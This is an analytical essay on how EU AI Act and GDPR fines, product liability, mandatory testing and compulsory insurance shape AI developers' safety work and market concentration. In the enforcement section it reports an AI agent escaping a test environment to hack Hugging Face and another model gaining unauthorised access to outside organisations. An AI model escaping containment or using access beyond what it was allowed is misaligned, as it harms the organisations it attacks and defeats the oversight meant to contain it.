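Data protection law threatens more modifiers than the AI Act does, because the GDPR's flat maximum fine of €20 million applies however the AI Act classifies them. That maximum is 100 times this start-up's computing bill. Founders and investors who know how little small firms have been fined have little reason to worry, but those who know only the maximum might abandon the project.

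Fines could therefore be a main cause of concentration among modifiers, though they can't be among firms that train models from scratch. This would happen only if a high flat maximum fine applied to many modifiers and their founders or investors took it seriously. Even then, paperwork and the difficulty of finding customers might keep out more firms than fines do.

Modifiers also depend on others to publish the models they start from. A group with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion over a model it gives away and earns nothing from directly. If the group stopped publishing models for that reason, every company that builds on them would lose future versions, including companies whose own maximum fine is only a few thousand euros.

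## Does the threat of paying produce safety work or withdrawal?

A firm that fears a large bill can make its product safer or stop selling it. Among large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984, moderate liability costs were associated with more research and very high costs with less (Viscusi and Moore, 1993, *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*). Viscusi and Moore measured liability costs by spending on liability insurance. At the average level, these costs raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The comparison can't fully rule out the alternative explanation that firms working with new and hazardous technology do more research and also pay higher premiums.

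*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarises earlier work which found that companies patented fewer medical devices when American states limited malpractice claims against doctors. Doctors who can be sued have more reason to buy safer equipment, so protecting them reduces the demand for it.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counted safety inventions for medical scanners, which neither of the studies above did. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation. Galasso and Luo compared eight categories of patents for controlling radiation with 132 other categories for the same kind of equipment, from 2005 to 2015. After the scandal, the average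 safety category gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the others, an increase of about 110%. When they used other medical products as the comparison, the increase was 36% to 87%. Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30%, though that estimate is less certain.

No liability rule had changed, and the American regulator concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. The pressure came mainly from customers. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, and hospitals replaced their scanners sooner. Some of the new safety features were simple alerts, but manufacturers also revived an old technique that reduced the dose much further, although it was slower and produced worse images. New firms entered the industry, but the largest manufacturers' share of innovations grew. Demand for safety can therefore favour big companies even when nobody is fined.

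Firms can also withdraw and work on safety at the same time. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that manufacturers introduced fewer new products in the categories of medical device that attracted lawsuits. But they did not patent less, and they seem to have developed safer devices.

### When suppliers withdrew

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then noticed that the implants were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 after many lawsuits. Patients next sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from supplying it. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

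DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, though it still sold them for temporary implants and other medical equipment. Other large suppliers left too. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest made customers agree to cover the supplier's legal losses and prove in advance that they had the insurance or assets to do so.

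Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new implants using patent applications from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose well-publicised failures could have discouraged research directly. Patents for other implants fell by 36% after 1990, relative to other medical devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the decline. The polymer suppliers patented as much as before, because their revenue from implants was only 0.005% of their revenue from other markets.

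A simple model shows why a supplier might leave rather than raise its price. Suppose the most that customers will pay for a unit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each sale exposes the supplier to an expected liability of *l*. The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability, it charges 0.50 and half the customers buy. If *l* is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and a quarter buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no customer will pay more than the expected liability, so the supplier leaves. Because *l* includes legal costs, a supplier that wins every trial can still be better off leaving.

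In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the harm some of those devices would have done.

Scanner manufacturers had good reasons to stay in the market, since scanners were a major business for them and they could redesign the product. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and had no control over their design. Galasso and Luo think AI start-ups could face a similar loss of supply, because the harm is hard to predict and many small firms would go bankrupt rather than pay. But most AI developers depend on selling access to their models, so they are unlikely to abandon all their business customers. They are more likely to do what DuPont did and drop the few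 uses that earn little and carry a lot of risk.

### Who is responsible when one firm builds on another's model?

Suppose a start-up with €1 million in assets builds a medical chatbot on a large developer's model, and the chatbot causes €50 million of injuries. The start-up goes bankrupt. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the model was defective, the large developer may be the only defendant able to pay.

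The AI Act divides duties according to what each firm does. Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The original supplier then no longer has the provider's duties for that system. Unless it has ruled out such changes, however, it must still give the help described earlier or risk a fine under Article 99(4)(da). Providers of high-risk systems must also agree in writing with their suppliers on what information and technical access the suppliers will give them.

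For general-purpose models, the original developer keeps its duties when someone else modifies the model. A modifier that passes the one-third threshold described earlier also becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others.

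The amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> to become a provider. Removing the model's safeguards might take less than 10<sup>20</sup>, a hundred-thousandth of that. The modifier would then have no duties as a model provider, even though it had made the model much more dangerous. The original developer, which has to assess and reduce systemic risks, might have to explain to the European Commission why its safeguards were so easy to remove.

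A developer in this position can screen its customers or refuse to supply them. Suppose a small customer brings in €25,000 of profit a year. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the customer's conduct exposes a breach by the developer and leads to the maximum fine under Article 101. Screening costs €10,000 and reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000.

| Developer | Most it can lose | Expected profit without screening | Expected profit with screening | Best choice |
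|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover €2m, assets €1m | €1m | €24,000 | €14,900 | Keep the customer, don't screen |
| Turnover €100m | €15m | €10,000 | €13,500 | Keep the customer and screen |
| Turnover €1bn | €30m | −€5,000 | €12,000 | Keep the customer and screen |
| Turnover €100bn | €3bn | −€2,975,000 | −€285,000 | Drop the customer |

The two mid-sized developers respond with safety work, screening the customer and keeping it. The largest withdraws by turning the customer away, and the customer can then go to the smallest, which doesn't screen because it has so little to lose. If the maximum fine were a flat €15 million, the largest developer would also screen the customer and keep it. A turnover-based maximum can therefore push risky customers away from the firms best able to supervise them.

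But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine over one small customer. If the largest developer expected a fine of €30 million instead, it would make the same choice as the developer with a turnover of €1 billion. It could also spread the cost of a screening system over thousands of customers.

### Have AI developers withdrawn or shifted the risk?

Meta is the clearest example of withdrawal. In 2024 it decided not to release in the EU its new models that handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its 2025 licence for the Llama 4 models also barred EU-based companies from using them directly, though Europeans could still use products that other firms had built with them. The main dispute was over training on personal data, so the GDPR was a more likely cause than the AI Act. Meta released the same models elsewhere, which suggests that the risk of European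 penalties affected where it offered them more than how safe it made them.

The Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's losses if someone else sues over how they use the models. That promise is worth at most €1 million if it comes from a start-up with assets of €1 million. Implant suppliers addressed this problem by demanding proof of insurance, but Meta's standard licence doesn't require it. Such promises have been common in software contracts since long before the AI Act, so they are weak evidence that developers fear its fines.

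Small customers have some protection against an unhelpful supplier. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Commission has opened a complaints channel for firms that build on a general-purpose model and believe its developer has fallen short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. This helps customers that already have a contract, but a customer the developer has refused to supply would have little basis for a complaint, since the Act doesn't generally require developers to sell to everyone.

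### Could mandatory testing make up for limited liability?

A developer may not know how harmful its model is until people use it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem with a model in which one developer sells to *N* households. The developer chooses how novel its product is. Greater novelty makes the product more useful but its harm less predictable. Let *u* be its value to users and φ² the harm to each person, in matching units. Once φ is known, society gains from a full release only if

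*u* ≥ (*N* + 1)φ²,

because the households and the developer all suffer the harm. A developer that pays no damages releases the product whenever *u* ≥ φ², since it considers only the harm to itself.

Making the developer pay for all the harm would fix this. Guerreiro and colleagues model limited liability as a cap on what the developer pays, equal to its revenue from the product in each period. Under this cap, a developer that knows the harm still makes the right decision, because selling a very harmful product would cost it all the revenue and leave it no reason to sell. The problem arises earlier, when the harm is uncertain and the developer can release the product without testing it.

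Suppose a product would earn 100, which is also its value to users. It has a 10% chance of causing 2,000 of harm and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is 200, so releasing it untested would cost society 100 on average. A small test would reveal whether the product is harmful.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected profit | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays up to its revenue, test optional | Releases at once | 90 | −100 |
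| Pays up to its revenue, test mandatory | Releases only if harmless | 90 | 90 |
| Pays up to 3% of its revenue, test mandatory | Releases whatever the test shows | 99.7 | −100 |

With a mandatory test, a developer that discovers the harm withdraws the product, because releasing it would earn 100, require paying 100, and expose the developer to some of the harm itself. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that mandatory testing and liability together come close to the best outcome when tests are cheap. Requiring a regulator's approval without liability falls short because the developer doesn't pay for the remaining harm from approved products, so it still makes them too novel.

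The last row of the table is not part of the paper's model. It shows that mandatory testing achieves little if the only penalty is a fine of 3% of turnover, because the developer keeps 97 even after learning that its product is dangerous. The fine could cancel out the product's revenue only if the developer's total turnover were at least 33 times as large. That might be true of a technology group with many other businesses, but not of a laboratory that sells one AI model. The laboratory would also need to face damages or an order to withdraw the model.

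Several of the model's other assumptions also make the result more likely. There is only one developer, so it can't lose customers to a competitor while testing. The test reveals the harm completely, even with a tiny group of users. Courts or regulators can trace all the harm to the developer and charge for it. The developer can withdraw the product afterwards, which a publisher of open weights can't do.

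*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a revised version of the paper, drops two of the more optimistic assumptions and reaches a different conclusion. First, a test now leaves some doubt about whether the product will cause harm. Suppose a tested product still has a 20% chance of causing the 2,000 of harm. The expected harm is 400, but the developer expects to pay only 20 and earn 100, so it releases the product.

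Second, developers may be more optimistic than society, and the regulator can't see what they believe. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 1% expects to pay only 20, even under unlimited liability. If the true chance is 10%, the expected harm is 200. In this case, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should limit how many people use a risky product during the test, then decide whether to approve it. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator should allow it only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

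The regulator has to do much more under this policy, because it must judge the test results itself rather than rely on a developer's fear of paying. But Chen et al. likewise conclude that liability can't achieve the best result for AI's extreme risks, and that regulations limiting those risks can do better. The AI Act falls between the two versions of the model, because the Commission can evaluate and restrict a general-purpose AI model, but a developer doesn't need approval before releasing one.

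Developers sometimes run such tests voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this as an example of the kind of testing they model. The project began four months before the Commission could fine model providers, though Anthropic knew those powers were coming. We therefore can't tell from the restricted release whether the prospect of a fine made any difference.

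### What has the EU's AI Office done so far?

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews confirmed in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

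*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests covering safety, security and copyright. The requests went to companies that develop or market models, not to small firms that build products on them. A company that refuses to answer can be fined for the refusal alone, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

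That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office asked the two developers for more information about the incidents because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

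Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (consolidated text, Osborne Clarke), and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. If the exemption applies, even a very high maximum fine gives developers no reason to make such tests safer, though they could still have to pay damages to the organisations their models attack.

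The Commission has also threatened more than fines. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could cost a successful developer far more than a fine. If EU customers provide a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, losing them would cost it about $2.6 billion a year at 2025 sales, nearly seven times its maximum fine.

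The office has few people to carry out these threats. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one for each company that received a request. The fines for high-risk systems, including those for failing to help a firm further down the supply chain, depend largely on national authorities, which are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, 高 reports.

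The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to do so. A fine in that time would have been very quick. The first large GDPR fine, €50 million for Google in France, came almost eight months after that law took effect. Becker's rule bases a fine on the harm and the chance that the offender is caught, but developers have seen too little enforcement to know what that chance is.

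Alongside the new rules, more than 180 organisations signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, and OpenAI extended its hidden markers to audio, according to 高. Companies that break the legal duties behind the code risk fines, which may have encouraged some to sign. But marking a recording as artificial doesn't make the model that produced it less able to hack another company. There is no comparable public evidence that developers now test their models more thoroughly because of the fines.

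### Why can't the effect of fines be separated from other motives?

If OpenAI doubled its spending on secure test environments in the autumn of 2026, fear of a fine would be one explanation. Another would be the Hugging Face attack, which became public less than two weeks before the Commission gained its powers. Engineers would have wanted to prevent another escape, customers would have asked what had gone wrong, and Hugging Face sued. All these pressures arrived within a few months, so nobody could tell from the timing of the spending which mattered most.

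The other motives could easily be stronger than the fine. At the one-in-fifty odds used earlier, OpenAI's expected penalty is about $7.8 million. If distrustful customers took away 1% of its 2025 revenue, it would lose $131 million, about 17 times as much. Customers alone can lead an industry to do much more safety work, as they did with the scanner manufacturers. A bank or hospital can similarly ask for test results before buying access to a model.

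Employees can also put pressure on a developer. Skilled researchers who think their employer is careless can leave for a competitor, and people who work with AI companies can report breaches confidentially to the Commission. Insurers may make demands as well, since Trout describes insurance as the main way liability reaches firms in practice. These pressures are hard to separate from penalties, because a fine can alarm customers, employees and insurers. A €10 million fine that would barely affect a large developer's accounts might still cost it a €200 million contract.

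Researchers also lack a good comparison group. As with the GDPR, every covered company became subject to the same fines on the same day. Developers usually sell much the same model worldwide, so extra testing for Europe would make the American version safer too, and a comparison between the two markets would find no difference even if the fines had worked. Developers don't publish safety spending in a standard form, and one company may count a security engineer as safety staff while another doesn't.

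Under the Act, developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the rules, while newer models have to comply already. Researchers could check whether the same company tests and documents its newer models more thoroughly than older ones it still sells. They would have to account for newer models usually being more capable, which is a reason to test them more even without a fine. A company might also stop selling an old model before the deadline, and it would be difficult to tell whether it did so to avoid the rules or because customers had switched to newer models.

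## Could compulsory insurance work for AI, and whom would it shut out?

Compulsory insurance could help the people a developer harms, but it would do little to help the developer pay fines. A liability policy pays the damages its holder owes to others. Many legal systems don't allow insurers to pay regulatory fines, because a fine that someone else pays hardly punishes the offender. Britain's financial regulator, for example, forbids the firms it supervises to insure against its fines. Elsewhere, whether insurance can cover a fine may depend on the type of fine and on whether the breach was deliberate. Insurers can often pay the legal costs even where they can't pay the fine, and cyber policies now cover regulatory investigations, according to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025).

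Liability insurance would not help a small developer pay a €15 million fine it couldn't otherwise afford. The insurer would lose nothing if a regulator fined the developer, so it would care about a skipped test only if skipping it made an accident more likely.

The ban also preserves the fine's deterrent effect. If the developer could insure against a one-in-fifty chance of the €15 million fine for a fixed €300,000 a year, it would pay the same premium whether or not it tested its models. A regulator that wants to be sure of being paid could instead ask for a surety bond, as Texas did with oil producers, so that the developer would still have something to lose.

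Insurance also probably won't work without liability law, since an insurer pays only what its customer owes (Weil and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). If the law doesn't make a developer pay for a cyberattack that criminals carried out with its model, a €1 billion policy against such attacks will be cheap, and the insurer will have no reason to prevent them. This is a problem in the EU, where the new product liability rules cover harm to people but not a company's losses.

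### What insurers cover in late 2026

Until recently, many businesses had some insurance against AI accidents without asking for it. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from a chatbot giving false information. Insurers have since begun to remove this cover. Bauer (2026) reports in *Three Ceilings* that in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude losses from generative AI, and that the insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion.

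In August, insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

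Insurers' main problem is that they often don't know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of whether a risk is insurable and strains five more.

A few specialists have entered this gap in the market. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) names Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the last of which employs Trout. Their typical customer is a young AI company whose business clients want reassurance about an unproven product.

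Large amounts of cover are much harder to find. In October 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI might have up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. That would pay 1.5% of a $20 billion judgment. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10% of the insured sum each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. Trout expects that hardly anyone would sell more than about $500 million of it. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the disasters that regulators of frontier AI worry about.

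This shortage can hurt small developers even if the law doesn't require them to insure. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling to large businesses. A hospital whose own insurer has excluded AI will have even more reason to ask how much its supplier can pay. Anthropic's filing to go public shows that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit (Sellers). A start-up could not credibly match that promise.

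### Trout's plan for a few large developers

Trout wants compulsory insurance only for the few frontier developers, and only for catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The insurer would have to be financially strong, and it could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, failures that spread through many AI agents, or chemical, biological or nuclear harms. Trout finished this research before joining the insurance company.

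The plan is a reaction to a more obvious one, which would require thousands of companies each to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for everyday accidents. Trout expects insurers would then exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, compete on price, and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If Google's captive insures Google, Google still bears the whole loss and no outsider has a reason to inspect its models. Trout would therefore bar companies from using captives to meet the requirement.

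Trout's first choice to sell a $2 billion policy is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, because AI companies would be paying for each other's accidents and could lend it engineers who understand the models. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, say it would also enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association to share the risk. Premiums would probably be higher under that arrangement, and Trout expects less investment in safety.

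*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes adding an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and government-backed reinsurance for the largest ones. Government backing would make insurance easier to buy, but if the state charged too little for the reinsurance, taxpayers would be subsidising dangerous models.

### How American nuclear plants insure each other

Nuclear power is the precedent for most of these plans. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant site must have $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the rest equally per reactor, up to about $158 million each. The two layers together provide $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay their shares only after an accident,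 and at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The industry owes nothing above the limit, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

The private layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, or 0.22% of the insured sum. The rates insurers suggested to Trout for AI are 27 to 45 times as high.

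Supporters conclude from this history that insurers can price a rare disaster with few data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, which Trout says was roughly right, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. Supporters also conclude that insurers can make an industry safer, since nuclear insurers inspect plants and employ nuclear engineers, and serious incidents have fallen by more than 90%. But government inspectors supervised the same plants throughout, so it's difficult to say how much of the improvement insurers caused.

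The scheme has also never had to cover a disaster on the scale it was built for. Its largest payout, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, was about $71 million, and no accident has reached the second layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, about half as much. Critics call the limit a subsidy for the nuclear industry.

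AI has far fewer firms to share a loss than the nuclear industry does. Five developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to match that industry's second layer of insurance, about nineteen times what one reactor owes. The richest could pay this, but a developer just behind the frontier would go bankrupt if required to contribute the same amount.

### Making competitors, investors or near misses pay

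Friedman proposes a scheme like the nuclear industry's second layer, but with unequal shares. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, its competitors would pay the rest of the damages. Each competitor's share would depend on its risk, judged by factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

If a developer that can pay €20 billion caused a €50 billion disaster, a competitor responsible for 40% of the remaining firms' risk would owe €12 billion of the €30 billion shortfall. If such a disaster had a one-in-1,000 chance each year, the competitor would expect to lose €12 million a year. It would therefore have reason to spend up to about that much each year on sharing safety tools with its rival or paying for audits of it.

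A developer might become careless if it can leave its bill to competitors. Friedman's main answer is that competitors would pay only once the developer had nothing left, so its owners would lose as much as they do now. But closing the developer could do harm if, for example, it were about to make a breakthrough in safety. In that case, Friedman would consider letting competitors pay earlier, perhaps as a loan that the developer had to repay.

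In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose raising money from investors instead of insurers or competitors, using catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose some or all of it.

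Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further 8% to 12% for taking such an uncertain risk, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five leading laboratories each paid $10 million a year, they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover between them. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether regulators made the bonds a condition of a licence. Even then, the five laboratories' combined cover would pay at most a quarter of a single $20 billion judgment.

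If catastrophe bonds were used to insure AI laboratories, safer laboratories would pay less, based on an index of safety practices that doesn't yet exist. The event that releases the money is also hard to define. Waiting for a court ruling would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more resources than allowed, would release the money quickly, but the payout might not reflect the harm. A catastrophe would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors would lose money on the bonds just when their other investments were falling.

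Weil, a law professor, has separately suggested punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of harm, far more than anyone could pay. The expected harm is €10 million. If the model also has a one-in-100 chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, a court could add €1 billion to the damages for that accident, making the developer's expected extra payment €10 million too. The €1 billion is the expected harm divided by the chance of having to pay, as in Becker's rule for fines.

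Punitive damages would work for a developer with more than €1 billion but would barely affect a start-up with €4 million. Insurance often couldn't cover the difference, because courts in California, New York and some other states don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which is as difficult for them as for a regulator setting a fine.

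### Would insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurance would do little for safety, because insurers have already failed in a similar market. In 2012 the American government hoped that cyber insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward customers who adopted them. The market grew, but insurers struggled to get complete data, since companies hid many attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

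Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of testing customers' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poor. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security paid about the same as before. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to insure, because the systems are more complex and so many companies rely on the same few models that one fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. They would prefer rules that require testing and incident reports.

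Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links the spread of this login check to nervous insurers. Trout adds that testers can cheaply and repeatedly attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

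Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017, when two large attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums, according to figures in Trout's earlier article. This is good evidence that they charged enough, but it doesn't show whether their customers became safer.

Trout's better argument is that even a crude premium can reduce risk. A developer whose premium rises with the number of people who use its model has a reason to release the model more slowly. It would have no extra reason to test the model, though, so Schwarcz and Wolff would still be right about care.

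Another supporter, writing in AI Frontiers (*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*), points to car insurers, who fund safety ratings because they pay for crashes. But car insurers can check their ratings against a huge number of crashes every year, which insurers of AI catastrophes could not do.

Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. After some cyberattacks, their lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing findings with the attacked company, in case they became evidence of negligence. Trout would make developers disclose more and hold them liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, so that hiding a mistake would save the insurer less. These changes would probably raise premiums. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* warns that wider no-fault liability would substantially increase the cost of compensating people through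 insurance.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that competing insurers with many customers would achieve little, and Trout agrees. Trout prefers a mutual or a joint association, neither of which has been tried for AI.

### Which developers would each design exclude?

The table shows how six developers near the frontier would be affected if every AI developer had to buy €500 million of catastrophe cover: a laboratory with €2 billion in the bank, two mid-sized companies with a turnover of €100 million, two modifiers with a turnover of €10 million, and a hobbyist. The laboratory can pay the premium from its cash, and the others leave the market if the premium exceeds a tenth of their turnover.

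In the first design, insurers can't tell the developers apart, so they charge each one €40 million, or 8% of the insured sum. In the second, they know each developer's chance of a full €500 million claim and charge twice what they expect to pay out. In the third, only developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model must insure, and the laboratory is the only one of the six above that threshold.

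| Developer | Yearly chance of a claim | Same premium for all | Premium based on risk | Duty above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1% | Pays €40m, stays | Pays €10m, stays | Must insure, stays |
| Mid-sized, careful | 0.2% | Leaves | Pays €2m, stays | Exempt |
| Mid-sized, careless | 2% | Leaves | Faces €20m, leaves | Exempt |
| Modifier, translation tool | 0.01% | Leaves | Pays €100,000, stays | Exempt |
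| Modifier, removes safeguards | 1% | Leaves | Faces €10m, leaves | Exempt |
| Hobbyist with open weights | 0.1% | Leaves | Faces €1m, leaves | Exempt |

The single premium excludes everyone except the laboratory, even the translation tool, whose expected harm is only €50,000 a year. This would concentrate the market much more than the Texas oil bonds, which drove out about 6% of producers.

Premiums based on risk give the best result. The careful companies stay, and the careless mid-sized company can stay too if it improves, because becoming as careful as its competitor would cut its premium by €18 million a year. If the necessary testing costs €5 million, the company will do it.

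But this depends on insurers knowing who is careful. If they can't tell the two modifiers apart, they must charge each about €2.5 million to break even, and both leave. Setting premiums by turnover, as in cyber insurance, would fail in the same way because the modifiers have the same turnover.

Regulators could require less cover from smaller developers, and Trout suggests that the amount could depend on how active a developer is. Suppose the required cover equals one year's turnover. At a premium of 8%, the translation-tool firm pays €800,000, which it can just afford. But turnover is a poor guide to how much cover a developer needs, just as it is to the right fine. The laboratory, with turnover of €5 million, would have to buy only €5 million of cover, though its model could do enormous damage.

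The duty to insure above 10<sup>26</sup> operations shuts out no developer, but it leaves five of the six uninsured, and those five account for about three quarters of the expected claims in the example. Because they pay no premium, they could charge less than the laboratory, which might attract risky customers. The case for such a threshold is much stronger if only the largest models can cause a catastrophe. If the laboratory's worst accident would cost €100 billion and the others' €500 million, insuring the laboratory addresses most of the danger.

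A revenue threshold of €500 million, like California's for its penalties, would instead exempt all six, including the laboratory. Crossing that threshold would also be expensive if the insurance requirement were as large as Trout's. At a premium of 8%, $2 billion of cover costs $160 million a year, or 32% of revenue for a firm that has just reached $500 million. Anthropic earned more than $160 million in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

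Firms may also design their products to stay under a threshold. The nuclear scheme's second layer applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in total. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plant would need at most $74 million of liability insurance and would owe nothing for accidents elsewhere. NuScale may have had good engineering reasons for choosing that size, but an AI developer could similarly stop training just below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or modify a large model that someone else had trained. Counting the original developer's computing power toward the threshold could cover developers who modify large models, but a firm that adapts one into a translation tool could then need the same insurance as a frontier laboratory.

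The insurer's ownership also affects which firms can enter the market. If the law required insurance and the only seller were a mutual owned by the leading developers, a newcomer would need its competitors' permission to operate. Trout says American competition law would prevent the mutual from arbitrarily refusing members. The members could still set safety standards that only large companies can afford, and a regulator might struggle to tell whether a costly standard was necessary. An association run by insurers would have less reason to keep new developers out, even if it charged more.

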